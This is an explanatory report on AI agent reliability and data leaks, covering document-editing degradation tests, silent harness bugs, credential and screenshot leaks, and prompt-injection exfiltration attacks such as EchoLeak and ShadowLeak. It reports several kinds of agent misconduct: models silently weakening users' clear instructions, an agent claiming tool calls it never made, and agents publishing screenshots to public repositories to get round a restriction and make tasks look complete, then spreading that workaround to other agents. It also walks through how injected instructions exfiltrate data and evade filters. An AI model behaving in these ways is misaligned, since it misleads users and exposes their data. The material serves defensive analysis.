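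The score can't show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage in a round trip. It also covers only reversible edits, which excludes tasks such as summarising. Half of the interactions are reversals that a real user would seldom request, so the results don't directly show how much damage 20 ordinary edits would do.

### How much the models lost

All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. The table shows six of the models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

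| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The results depended heavily on the type of document. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only domain in which most models were ready, and 17 of the 19 models preserved the code without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 domains. The Python result covers only whether models preserved existing code while editing it. An agent can also write new code that passes its tests but is insecure.

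Models did more damage to longer documents. In a separate experiment on five domains, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The main experiment also gave models related files that they didn't need, and removing these raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

In the main experiment the models had no tools and had to write out each edited document themselves. An agent could do better by running a short program that changes only the relevant lines. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving four GPT models a basic harness that let them read and write files and run code. All four did worse, by about six points on average, and GPT 5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

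One likely reason is that the models had two to five times as much text to process when they used tools. They also often used the tools to write out file contents directly instead of editing the files with code. GPT 4.1 used code for only about 10% of its edits, compared with 45% for GPT 5.4, so stronger models may gain more from tools.

### Most of the damage comes in a few large failures

Gemini 3.1 Pro did not lose the same share of the remaining content on each round trip. It kept 0.968 of the content after the first. At that rate, it would have kept 0.72 after ten, but its measured score was 0.809.

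For the first six round trips, the predicted score of 0.82 is fairly close to the model's actual score of 0.84. The model then lost only three more points over the last four round trips.

Repetition probably explains some of this. Most documents came with fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips often repeated earlier ones. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat one edit and its inverse for all ten round trips. Its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it rotated through different edits. If a user kept asking for new kinds of edits, the damage might therefore continue at closer to the early rate.

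Averaging also makes the losses appear to slow down. Suppose half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average score after one round trip is 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten, it is about 76, whereas it would be about 72 if every document lost 3.2% per round trip. The average falls more slowly even though neither group's rate has changed.

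Damage built up much less smoothly in individual runs than in the averages. Critical failures accounted for at least 80% of every model's total loss, and many round trips did almost no damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of runs during the first round trip and in 38% of runs by the end.

This makes early spot checks a poor safeguard. In 100 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a user who carefully checked only the first round trip would find about six or seven critical failures. About 32 other runs would pass that check but have their first critical failure later. Early results can also mislead someone choosing between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, but after 20 they were about 16 points apart.

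When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, the losses slowed but did not stop. GPT 5.4's score fell from 73 after 20 interactions to 59 after 100.

### Stronger models leave damage that is harder to see

Laban and colleagues counted the items in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, to separate deleted content from altered content. Suppose a ledger with 200 entries comes back with 190 and a score of 0.80. The missing entries account for 0.05 of the loss, and errors in the remaining entries account for the other 0.15.

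Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The method can miss a deletion if the model also invents a new entry, because the count stays the same. But when Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures by type, deletion still made up only 28% of them for Claude 4.6 Opus.

A user may notice that a ledger has shrunk by half without reading it, but if every entry is present and some amounts are wrong, the user has to check the amounts to find the errors. Stronger models did less damage overall, but a larger share of that damage was of this less visible kind.

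Asking another AI model to check the work may not solve the problem. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well 9,851 edited documents preserved the originals, and compared its ratings with the scores from their own programs. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means both methods put the documents in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.47. AI judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

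The similarity programs also miss some damage, so their errors may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the judge did worst when a document's length showed no sign of damage, which is also when a human reader is most likely to miss it.

### What the test says about current products

In response to discussion of the paper, its researchers had published a clarification by mid-May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long delegated work with little human checking, not a measure of a model's overall ability or of whether users get what they need. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and tools built for particular kinds of document.

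This is a fair objection to reading the 25% average loss as a forecast for any particular product. A ledger program that rejects an edit when the totals change would catch many errors that the basic harness let through. But the clarification gives no figures for how much such checks help, and an organisation that connects a model to its files through a simple harness may have none.

The scores also come from older models. The newest GPT model tested, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and models now in use include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. These may well score higher, since the best GPT score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

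Newer models can also depart from what a user wanted without making an editing mistake. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It measured how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined.

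These percentages count requests, so they aren't comparable with the share of content lost in DELEGATE-52. The cause also seems different. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes, their replies in 75.4% of cases included an admission that they had substituted their own judgement. A model may agree with an accusation because a user keeps pressing it, so these admissions are weak evidence of why the changes happened. The user receives a fluent document and can find the change only by comparing it with the original request.

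### Silent errors in bug reports

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched public bug reports to find out which failures people run into when they use agents, something laboratory tests can't show. They studied two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI.

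The study began with 32,373 reports and requests filed up to April 2026. Automatic filters removed those that didn't describe a bug, didn't involve a call to a model or had attracted too little discussion to analyse. Two researchers read the remaining 3,037 and identified 255 "agent-reactive" bugs, which occur only when a model responds in a particular way and the harness handles that response badly.

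Silent errors were the most common symptom, accounting for 108 of the 255 reports (42%). In these cases the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result without a warning. The rest were 71 crashes, 34 cases in which an error message replaced the normal output, 33 in which the agent kept repeating an action, and nine in which it stopped responding.

In one Codex report, the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness condensed its long history into a summary that left out the edits. The agent then behaved as if it had just started, wrote a new plan and waited for the user. The user had to compare the conversation with the files to discover what had gone wrong.

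In another Codex report, the agent said it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

The harness can also damage correct work. In a Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a valid description of a code change, and the description contained backticks, which often mark code. The harness passed the description through the command shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, and the shell dropped that text. Checking only the model's output would not have revealed the problem.

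A harness can usually check the form of a model's output more easily than its truth. The error was silent in 54 of the 67 reports where a model ignored an instruction, and in 18 of the 20 where it made a false statement about what it had done or seen. But when a model called a tool with a value that the tool or harness couldn't handle, only nine of 62 cases were silent. Most of the others caused a crash, a loop or an error message.

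Developers also changed the harness less often for ignored instructions and false statements, the bugs that tended to be silent. They accepted a harness fix in 12 of the 87 reports about these bugs (14%), compared with 50 of the other 168 (30%). In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the fix had to come from the model.

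Chen and colleagues' figures probably understate the share of silent errors, because users report a silent error only if they notice it, while a crash is hard to miss. The requirement for discussion may have raised or lowered the share, since puzzling bugs can attract comments but bugs that nobody can reproduce may attract few. The share also varied widely by project, from 68% of the Codex bugs to 11% of the LangChain bugs, where crashes dominated.

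### Wrong numbers from services that report success

An agent can also process the data it receives correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the data came from a faulty response. Kaynar and colleagues planted faulty responses and showed that agents often accept them. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, checked whether real services produce such responses.

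Researchers sent requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly misnamed filter, to the APIs (interfaces through which programs request data) of 15 public research services. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter, counted every record and reported success. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 results when the correct number was 4,225. A user might spot an error that large, but iNaturalist, which collects wildlife observations, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and either number looks reasonable.

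Three services ignored a filter if its value contained a typing error. Six of the 14 services that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 services had at least one of these faults.

Dip and colleagues built test services with planted faults to find out what would stop agents from repeating wrong numbers. The agents had to count how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. The services returned only a total, so an agent couldn't check the answer by reading the records.

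The remedy relies on a check that the harness can make without knowing the right answer. Suppose an agent asks how many tumour samples passed quality control. The harness also requests the number that didn't pass, and the two counts should add up to the total number of tumour samples. If 90 of 120 samples passed, the harness should get 90 and 30. A service that ignores the quality-control condition will return 120 both times, and the harness can detect the error because the counts add up to 240 instead of 120.

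The researchers then compared different ways of using this check, with seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

| What the harness did | Wrong answers when a fault was present | Range across models | Correct answers when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
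| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone made little difference, even though the agents had noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents seem to have assumed they had to give a number. Once the prompt explicitly allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

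Allowing the agent to give no answer didn't help without the check. When the prompt allowed this but gave no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong. An AI judge that saw only the service's response did little better, because a wrong count looks just like a right one. Even when the harness blocked every answer this judge flagged, 70.8% of answers were wrong. When the judge had the results of the extra queries, blocking the answers it flagged reduced this to 6.1%.

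The three more capable models also needed the remedy. Without any check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a fault, more than the average for the open-weight models. A warning with permission to give no answer cut its wrong answers to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna was still wrong in 45.1% of runs with the same combination. Withholding the number kept wrong answers to at most 1.4% for all three models.

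The drawback of the withholding harness is that the user often gets no number. When a fault was present, agents with this harness answered that the count was impossible to determine in 95.8% of runs. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, these agents would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Agents with no check would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Getting fewer answers is worth accepting to reduce silent harm, because a user who gets no answer knows there is a problem.

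These results come from the researchers' own services, where every planted fault persisted when the agent tried again. On nine of the real services, a simpler check prevented most of the wrong answers. Dip and colleagues gave the open-weight models documentation with one wrong filter name, and without a check 89.8% of their answers were wrong. When the harness rejected any filter that wasn't on the service's published list, 21.0% were wrong and 70.8% were correct. Here the agents could often recover, because the rejection prompted them to look for the right name.

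Neither check catches everything. The list of filters doesn't help when a filter's name is right but its value is wrong. When iNaturalist's documentation gave dates in the wrong format, the service ignored them, and every answer was wrong despite the check. The arithmetic check can't detect a fault that keeps the totals consistent, such as a service counting every label that begins with a word when the agent asked for an exact match. On six new types of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing their system, the harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

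## How do credentials and personal data leak during an agent's ordinary work?

An agent can complete a task correctly and still leave the result where strangers can read it. According to *PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow released on 29 September 2026, coding agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from developers at over 300 organisations. Developers had asked to see pictures of finished work, and the agents had no private way to attach them. Nobody had attacked the organisations or planted instructions for the agents.

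Passwords and access keys leak in similarly ordinary ways. Anyone who has copied a key can use it until the owner cancels it, even if the exposed copy is deleted. In Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), half of the keys that still worked had been public for more than two years.

### How the screenshots became public

Developers on GitHub usually propose a change through a pull request, a page where colleagues review the change before accepting it. If it affects how a screen looks, the reviewers want before-and-after pictures, which a person can drag into the page in a browser. Coding agents mostly work by typing commands in a terminal, and GitHub's command-line program could write only text until GitHub (2026) added image uploads on 1 September.

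The leaks that Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change had worked. The agent made the change, took screenshots and found that it couldn't attach them to the private pull request. It created a public repository (a project folder on GitHub that anyone can open), uploaded the screenshots and linked to them from the pull request, where the reviewers saw them as expected.

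Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The task was to change the colour of a header in a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted in its reasoning that GitHub fetches pull request images anonymously, so any stored in the private repository would appear broken. It was also trying to keep everything except one file out of that repository. It concluded that it could meet both requirements only by hosting the images elsewhere, so it created a public repository for them.

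The agent could also have told the developer that it couldn't attach the pictures, which would have shown that the task was unfinished. Instead, it put them in a public repository, and the task looked complete. The agent stated in its reasoning that the new repository was public, but a developer who already has the right pictures has little reason to read that reasoning or check where the pictures are stored.

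Some of the pictures contained sensitive information. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published billing records belonging to a utility company. A financial firm's screenshots showed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, an open-source program that puts screenshots in a public repository unless the user changes its settings. Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the tool's documentation warns users about this. But at several large organisations, the agent found and used the tool to get round the restriction, so the developer may never have seen the warning.

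The workaround could also spread from one agent to others. At one software company, agents began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a file of instructions loaded when needed, and were applying it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

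### Why company scans missed the screenshots

In 93% of the cases, the pictures were in a repository under an employee's personal account. A security team that scans only the company's GitHub account would miss them. To find them, it would have to list everyone who has contributed to the company's private code, including people who have left, and search their personal accounts.

Even a scan of the right account could miss the leak, because programs that look for exposed passwords search text and generally can't read a password or a customer's name in a picture. Some of the pictures were also attached to releases, the packaged versions of a program that GitHub stores separately, so the repository's file list looked empty.

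Glow doesn't report how long the pictures were public. The best estimate comes from the software company, whose leak began in early July. Glow started notifying organisations on 9 September, so if the company first heard about the leak from Glow, its earliest pictures had been public for at least nine weeks. The manufacturer's billing records were still online when Glow contacted it, but Glow doesn't say when the agent uploaded them.

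These delays ended because an outside company, Glow, searched for leaks. Glow sells software that controls what agents can do, so it had a commercial reason to search and has one to emphasise what it found. Heaton notes that Glow hasn't published how it found or counted the pictures. According to Heaton, the news site The Hacker News made its own check, found about 130 public repositories that gitshot had created, and confirmed from the tool's code that gitshot publishes to a public repository by default. This is good evidence that the leaks happened as Glow describes, but the totals of 13,000 pictures and 300 organisations still depend on Glow's count.

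The agents in these cases resemble careless employees more than intruders. McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Insider Threat* that agents fit the standard definitions of an insider threat, which depend on access and not on intent. The closest figure from older research is therefore IBM's mean of 162 days to identify a breach caused by an insider's error. Nine weeks is shorter, but it is a minimum from one company, and other organisations may have leaks that neither they nor Glow have found.

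A public leak can also begin when a person decides to publish an app. The apps that Red Access found exposing corporate data were built with tools such as Lovable and Replit, which let people without engineering skills make software. Axios reports that employees were publishing internal tools this way, often without company oversight or basic access controls. An employee who publishes an app knows it is online, but a developer may not know that an agent has created a second repository.

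### How keys get into code, terminals and prompts

Programs often identify themselves to a service with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Security specialists call keys, passwords and similar credentials "secrets". Developers are supposed to store secrets separately from the code, but an agent trying to get a program running may write a key directly into the code. The agent may also save its work with a command that includes every file in the folder, even a settings file containing passwords.

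Version control software keeps old commits, which are saved sets of changes. If an agent adds a key in one commit and removes it in the next, the key disappears from the current version but remains in the history. Anyone who copies a public repository normally gets that history too.

A key can also leak without being written into the code. Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to find out why its invoicing program can't send email. The agent runs a command that lists the program's settings, and the output includes the email password. The harness passes the output to the model as part of its context, which is the text the model works from at each step. If the model runs on another company's servers, the password has left the wholesaler's computers. The password is also in the transcript, and the agent may repeat it in a bug report or a message to a colleague.

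*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. An agent that looks up only the setting it needs would expose far less, but printing everything is often the quickest way to find a fault.

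Agents also need their own credentials. Many connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and setup instructions for these connections often recommend putting credentials directly in a configuration file. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets exposed in the MCP configuration files it studied, according to SecurityBrief US. About 28% of the incidents in its research began outside code repositories, in places such as the messaging service Slack and the task tracker Jira. An agent with access to these services can pick up a password that an employee posted there months earlier.

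### Do agents leak more secrets than people do?

GitGuardian detected about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before (*The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, 2026). It found secrets in roughly 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of commits across public GitHub.

This comparison doesn't establish that the agent caused the extra leaks. People who use coding agents may work more often on new projects that connect to many paid services and so have more keys to leak. A commit made with an agent may also contain more code than an ordinary one. A person usually had the chance to review the commit before publishing it, so the higher rate may partly reflect how carefully people check an agent's work.

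The number of public commits that GitGuardian scanned rose by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of new secrets it found in them. The average commit therefore contained about 6% fewer new secrets than in 2024, even as AI coding tools became common. The simplest explanation for the record number of leaked secrets is that people and agents published far more code. Each leak is still a risk to the key's owner, since an intruder may need only one working key.

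### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets that were valid when they leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026. A year earlier the figure was 70%, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If both figures cover the same set of secrets, owners cancelled only about one in twelve of the working ones during that year.

GitGuardian says that security teams most often lack a repeatable process for dealing with a leaked secret. Cancelling a key is quick, but it breaks every program that uses the key. Somebody has to find those programs and give them a new key, which is difficult if the person who created the old one has left or an agent copied it into several places.

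Truffle Security, which sells a tool for finding secrets, searched for credentials in a snapshot of 224 million public repositories with a cutoff of 7 August 2025. In late July 2026 it tested the credentials with the services that issued them, and 543,699 still worked. The median one had been public for 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

Truffle Security measured only keys that nobody had cancelled, so 784 days isn't the typical life of a leaked key. If 100 keys leaked on the same day and their owners cancelled 90 of them within a week, a search for working keys two years later would find only the other ten, with a median exposure of two years. The snapshot's age also matters, because every key in it had leaked at least 354 days before the test. GitGuardian avoided this problem by starting with keys that were valid in 2022 and counting how many survived, and it also found that most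 lasted for years.

Truffle Security's count probably misses some working keys. The snapshot includes only the current version of each repository's main branch, so it leaves out deleted keys that remain in the history. The test also requires a service that can confirm whether a key is valid, and GitGuardian estimates that about 46% of critical secrets have no such check from the company that issued them.

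GitHub now blocks many leaks with "push protection", which stops an upload if it contains text in the format of a known type of key. Truffle Security found that push protection roughly halved the rate at which the keys it recognises reached public code. But 51.8% of the keys that still worked were in formats it doesn't recognise, and nearly 200,000 had reached GitHub after GitHub turned the protection on by default.

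Neither company's figures on how long leaked keys last are specific to agents. GitGuardian followed keys leaked in 2022, before coding agents were in use, so those leaks came from people. Keys that agents leak could plausibly last longer, because a developer may remember pasting a key into a file but may never have known that an agent did so.

### Confidential figures in public reports

An agent can also include confidential information in something it is allowed to publish. Cyberhaven, a data-security company, tested this with simulated tasks in which agents had permission to publish externally. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026).

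*資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes tests in which agents had to write public performance reports using confidential board papers and internal reports. According to the article, the models tested were DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, and they disclosed secrets even when explicitly instructed to keep the material confidential.

Every task behind the 87% result gave the agent secret papers as raw material for a public document, which is among the riskiest kinds of office work, so the result doesn't show that agents leak secrets in most of their work. A careful employee would also have to decide which figures in a board paper were safe to publish, and it would be useful to know how often employees given the same task make mistakes. Cyberhaven (2026) also has a commercial interest in the result, because it launched a product called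 Agentic Data Security on 5 November 2026, less than three weeks before the first of these articles appeared.

Still, the test shows why a manager might not notice such a leak. The report contains accurate figures and answers the request. To find the disclosure, the manager would have to compare the report with the board papers and know which figures the company had already made public.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

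Companies often label documents and emails as confidential and set rules meant to stop AI tools from using them. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, caused its chat feature to summarise confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite such rules.

Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January, according to its service notice, and began rolling out a fix in early February. The security news site BleepingComputer reported the notice on 18 February, four weeks after the detection. The site dated the start of the problem only to late January, so the published dates don't show how long the fault went undetected.

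Users had little chance of spotting the fault. To notice it, someone who asked Copilot about a project and got a good summary would have had to realise that part of the summary came from a labelled email and that a company rule should have kept that email out.

Microsoft said the fault didn't give anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the damage was much smaller than in the screenshot case, where anyone on the internet could open the files. But a company that had promised a client it would keep certain emails away from AI tools had still broken that promise without knowing it.

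### Exposure and misuse

A leak exposes information as soon as an unauthorised person could read or use it, even if nobody ever does. Exposure is usually easier to prove than misuse, because the file is still online or the key still works.

In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leaked a key on GitHub. No agent was involved. For two months, anyone who found the key could have used xAI's private models, some of which seemed to be built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The length of the exposure doesn't show whether a stranger ever used the key.

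The owner of a leaked key can look for misuse in the records of the service that issued it. But a stranger's requests use the same valid key as the owner's programs do, so they may stand out only if they come from an unusual place or are for something unusual. The owner can also plant a canary, a fake key that no legitimate program uses, but this detects only use of the fake key, not misuse of real ones.

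Public screenshots are even harder to investigate, because a visitor can view them without logging in and keep a copy after the owner deletes the original. Heaton sensibly advises companies to assume, as a precaution, that somebody has copied any public screenshot, but this advice isn't evidence that anyone did.

Misuse can also begin long before the owner discovers the exposure. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that AI agents search GitHub for secrets and exploit them before security teams can cancel them. GitGuardian sponsored the article, so it is weak evidence of how common such attacks are. But if attackers do move that quickly, cancelling a key after nine weeks may prevent further misuse without preventing the first theft.

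Measuring from exposure or from misuse can therefore give very different delays for the same leak. Suppose the wholesaler's agent publishes a key on 1 April, a stranger first uses it on 20 June and the wholesaler finds out on 30 June. The delay is 90 days from the exposure but only ten from the misuse. If the stranger had never used the key, a record that counts only misuse would contain no incident.

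## How does prompt injection take data out without a visible sign?

Prompt injection lets an outsider cause a leak deliberately, whereas the screenshot leaks involved no attacker. An agent that obeys instructions planted in an email or web page may send private data to the attacker in what looks like a routine request for an image or web page, then give its user a normal answer. In one test by researchers at eBay, 95% of successful attacks left the answer looking normal.

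Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws, and there are no known victims in either case. But the records that could reveal a theft may be incomplete, and some belong to the provider rather than the victim.

### The three conditions

A model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as parts of one long text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from, so they may follow a stranger's instruction as readily as their user's.

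Prompt injection puts data at risk when an agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can read the customer list, incoming email and web pages. A stranger can email it an instruction to look up a customer and open a web page whose address contains the customer's details. This theft would fail if the agent lacked any one of these abilities.

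People can easily overlook that an agent without permission to send messages can still send data through a tool meant only for reading. Every request for a web page includes the page's address, and the server that receives the request can record it. If the agent adds a customer's phone number to the address, the server's owner gets the number even if the page doesn't exist.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the outgoing request

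Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions in early 2025. It could search an employee's emails, files and chats, anyone could email the employee, and its answers could include images that the employee's browser would load from the internet. An earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, leaked data only if the user clicked a link, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found an attack, EchoLeak, that needed no click.

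The EchoLeak attack began with an email written as if for a human reader. The email never mentioned AI or Copilot, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't recognise it. The researchers also divided the email into sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The employee didn't have to open the email.

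When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, Copilot retrieved the email. The planted instructions told it to put the most sensitive information it had into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser then automatically tried to load the image.

Another Microsoft protection let the browser load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The researchers sent the image request to that service, which passed it on to their server with the data included.

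The employee saw an answer that didn't mention the email, because the instructions had told Copilot not to refer to it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compares the only other visible effect to a broken link or image. Microsoft's current documentation of Copilot's audit log suggests what an investigator could have found afterwards, though the log may have been different in early 2025.

| Step | What the employee saw | Where a trace could remain |
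|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | An ordinary-looking message | The mailbox |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Nothing | The audit log, which lists the emails and files that Copilot read |
| Copilot writes its answer | A normal answer | The stored answer, which the audit log identifies only by a number |
| The browser requests the image | What looked like a broken image | Browser or network records of a request to a Microsoft address |
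| The Teams service passes the request on | Nothing | The attacker's server, and Microsoft's servers if they kept a record |

The audit log can flag an injection only if Microsoft's filter detects it, and EchoLeak got past the filter. The common log fields listed in the documentation also don't include outgoing requests. An investigator might see that Copilot had read an email from outside the company, but Copilot normally reads such emails.

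The text of the answer would be more useful, since it contained the image's address. Microsoft leaves the text of questions and answers out of the audit log for privacy and security reasons, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Investigators can retrieve it with a separate tool for legal and compliance inquiries, but they would need a reason to suspect that conversation.

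Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security reported it. In 2026, Microsoft recorded another flaw, which it had already fixed, that let outsiders get information through Copilot.

### When the request comes from the provider's servers

EchoLeak's request at least started in the employee's browser. In ShadowLeak, also from 2025, the request never touched the victim's computer or network.

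Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. The security company's researchers connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and emailed that account instructions that a person might not see, for example because the text was white on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a URL containing them.

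Deep Research's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request went straight from there to the attacker. Any software the victim's company used to inspect web traffic or monitor laptops would have had nothing to inspect, and the user saw no broken image.

An employer could have seen slightly more of EchoLeak, but its network records would have shown only a browser contacting Microsoft Teams, which browsers in many offices do all day. To identify the theft, somebody would have had to examine the full web address, which encryption normally hides from network equipment unless the company decrypts the traffic.

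A company that runs an agent on its own computers can record every request the agent makes. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the company depends on the provider to keep and examine those records. The provider may not know which data the company considers private, so neither has everything it needs to recognise a leak.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September.

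### Instructions that act in a later session

Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences, and the harness gives these to the model in later sessions. If an attacker gets an instruction into the notes, the instruction can take effect long after the agent read the text that planted it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that poisoned memory was one of four ways research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

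Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads a supplier's email on 2 March. The email contains a hidden instruction to remember that a second address should get a copy of every order confirmation, and the agent saves this as a preference. On 20 April, in a new session, the agent confirms an order and sends the attacker a copy.

The April transcript shows an agent following what looks like its owner's preference, and the email that caused the leak appears only in the March transcript. The harm begins on 20 April, when data first leaves the company, 49 days after the first trace. If the wholesaler keeps transcripts for only 30 days, the March transcript is gone before the harm begins. Deleting the supplier's email wouldn't stop the leak, because the saved note would remain.

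Constantin's example comes from researchers, so it is evidence that the method can work but not that criminals use it. Saved instructions can have lasting effects in real companies, as the screenshot workaround did, although agents wrote that workaround themselves.

### A test of leaks behind normal answers

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent would leak a secret while appearing to do its job. They built an agent that automatically fetched any web page its user mentioned, and put a fake secret in the model's context. The user always asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

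The researchers placed the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and the instruction told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages. The answer looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks, so in about 84% of the 480 runs, the agent contacted the server and the user saw nothing wrong. A company that checked only its agents' answers would have missed almost all of these attacks.

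Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when it was told to send the whole secret at once. But a short piece looks less like a password or key, so a filter that searches outgoing requests for complete secrets could miss it.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences in 30 runs each. Warning the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the share of runs that contacted the server from 100% to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference by itself, and using both measures reduced the share to 57%.

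Blocking requests to unapproved sites worked much better. The agent still tried to contact the server in every run, but no request got through. The software can also record each blocked request, which could make an attack easier to detect. However, this defence depended on the server being clearly outside the approved list. EchoLeak got past a similar list by using an approved Microsoft service, and Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can route data through legitimate sites.

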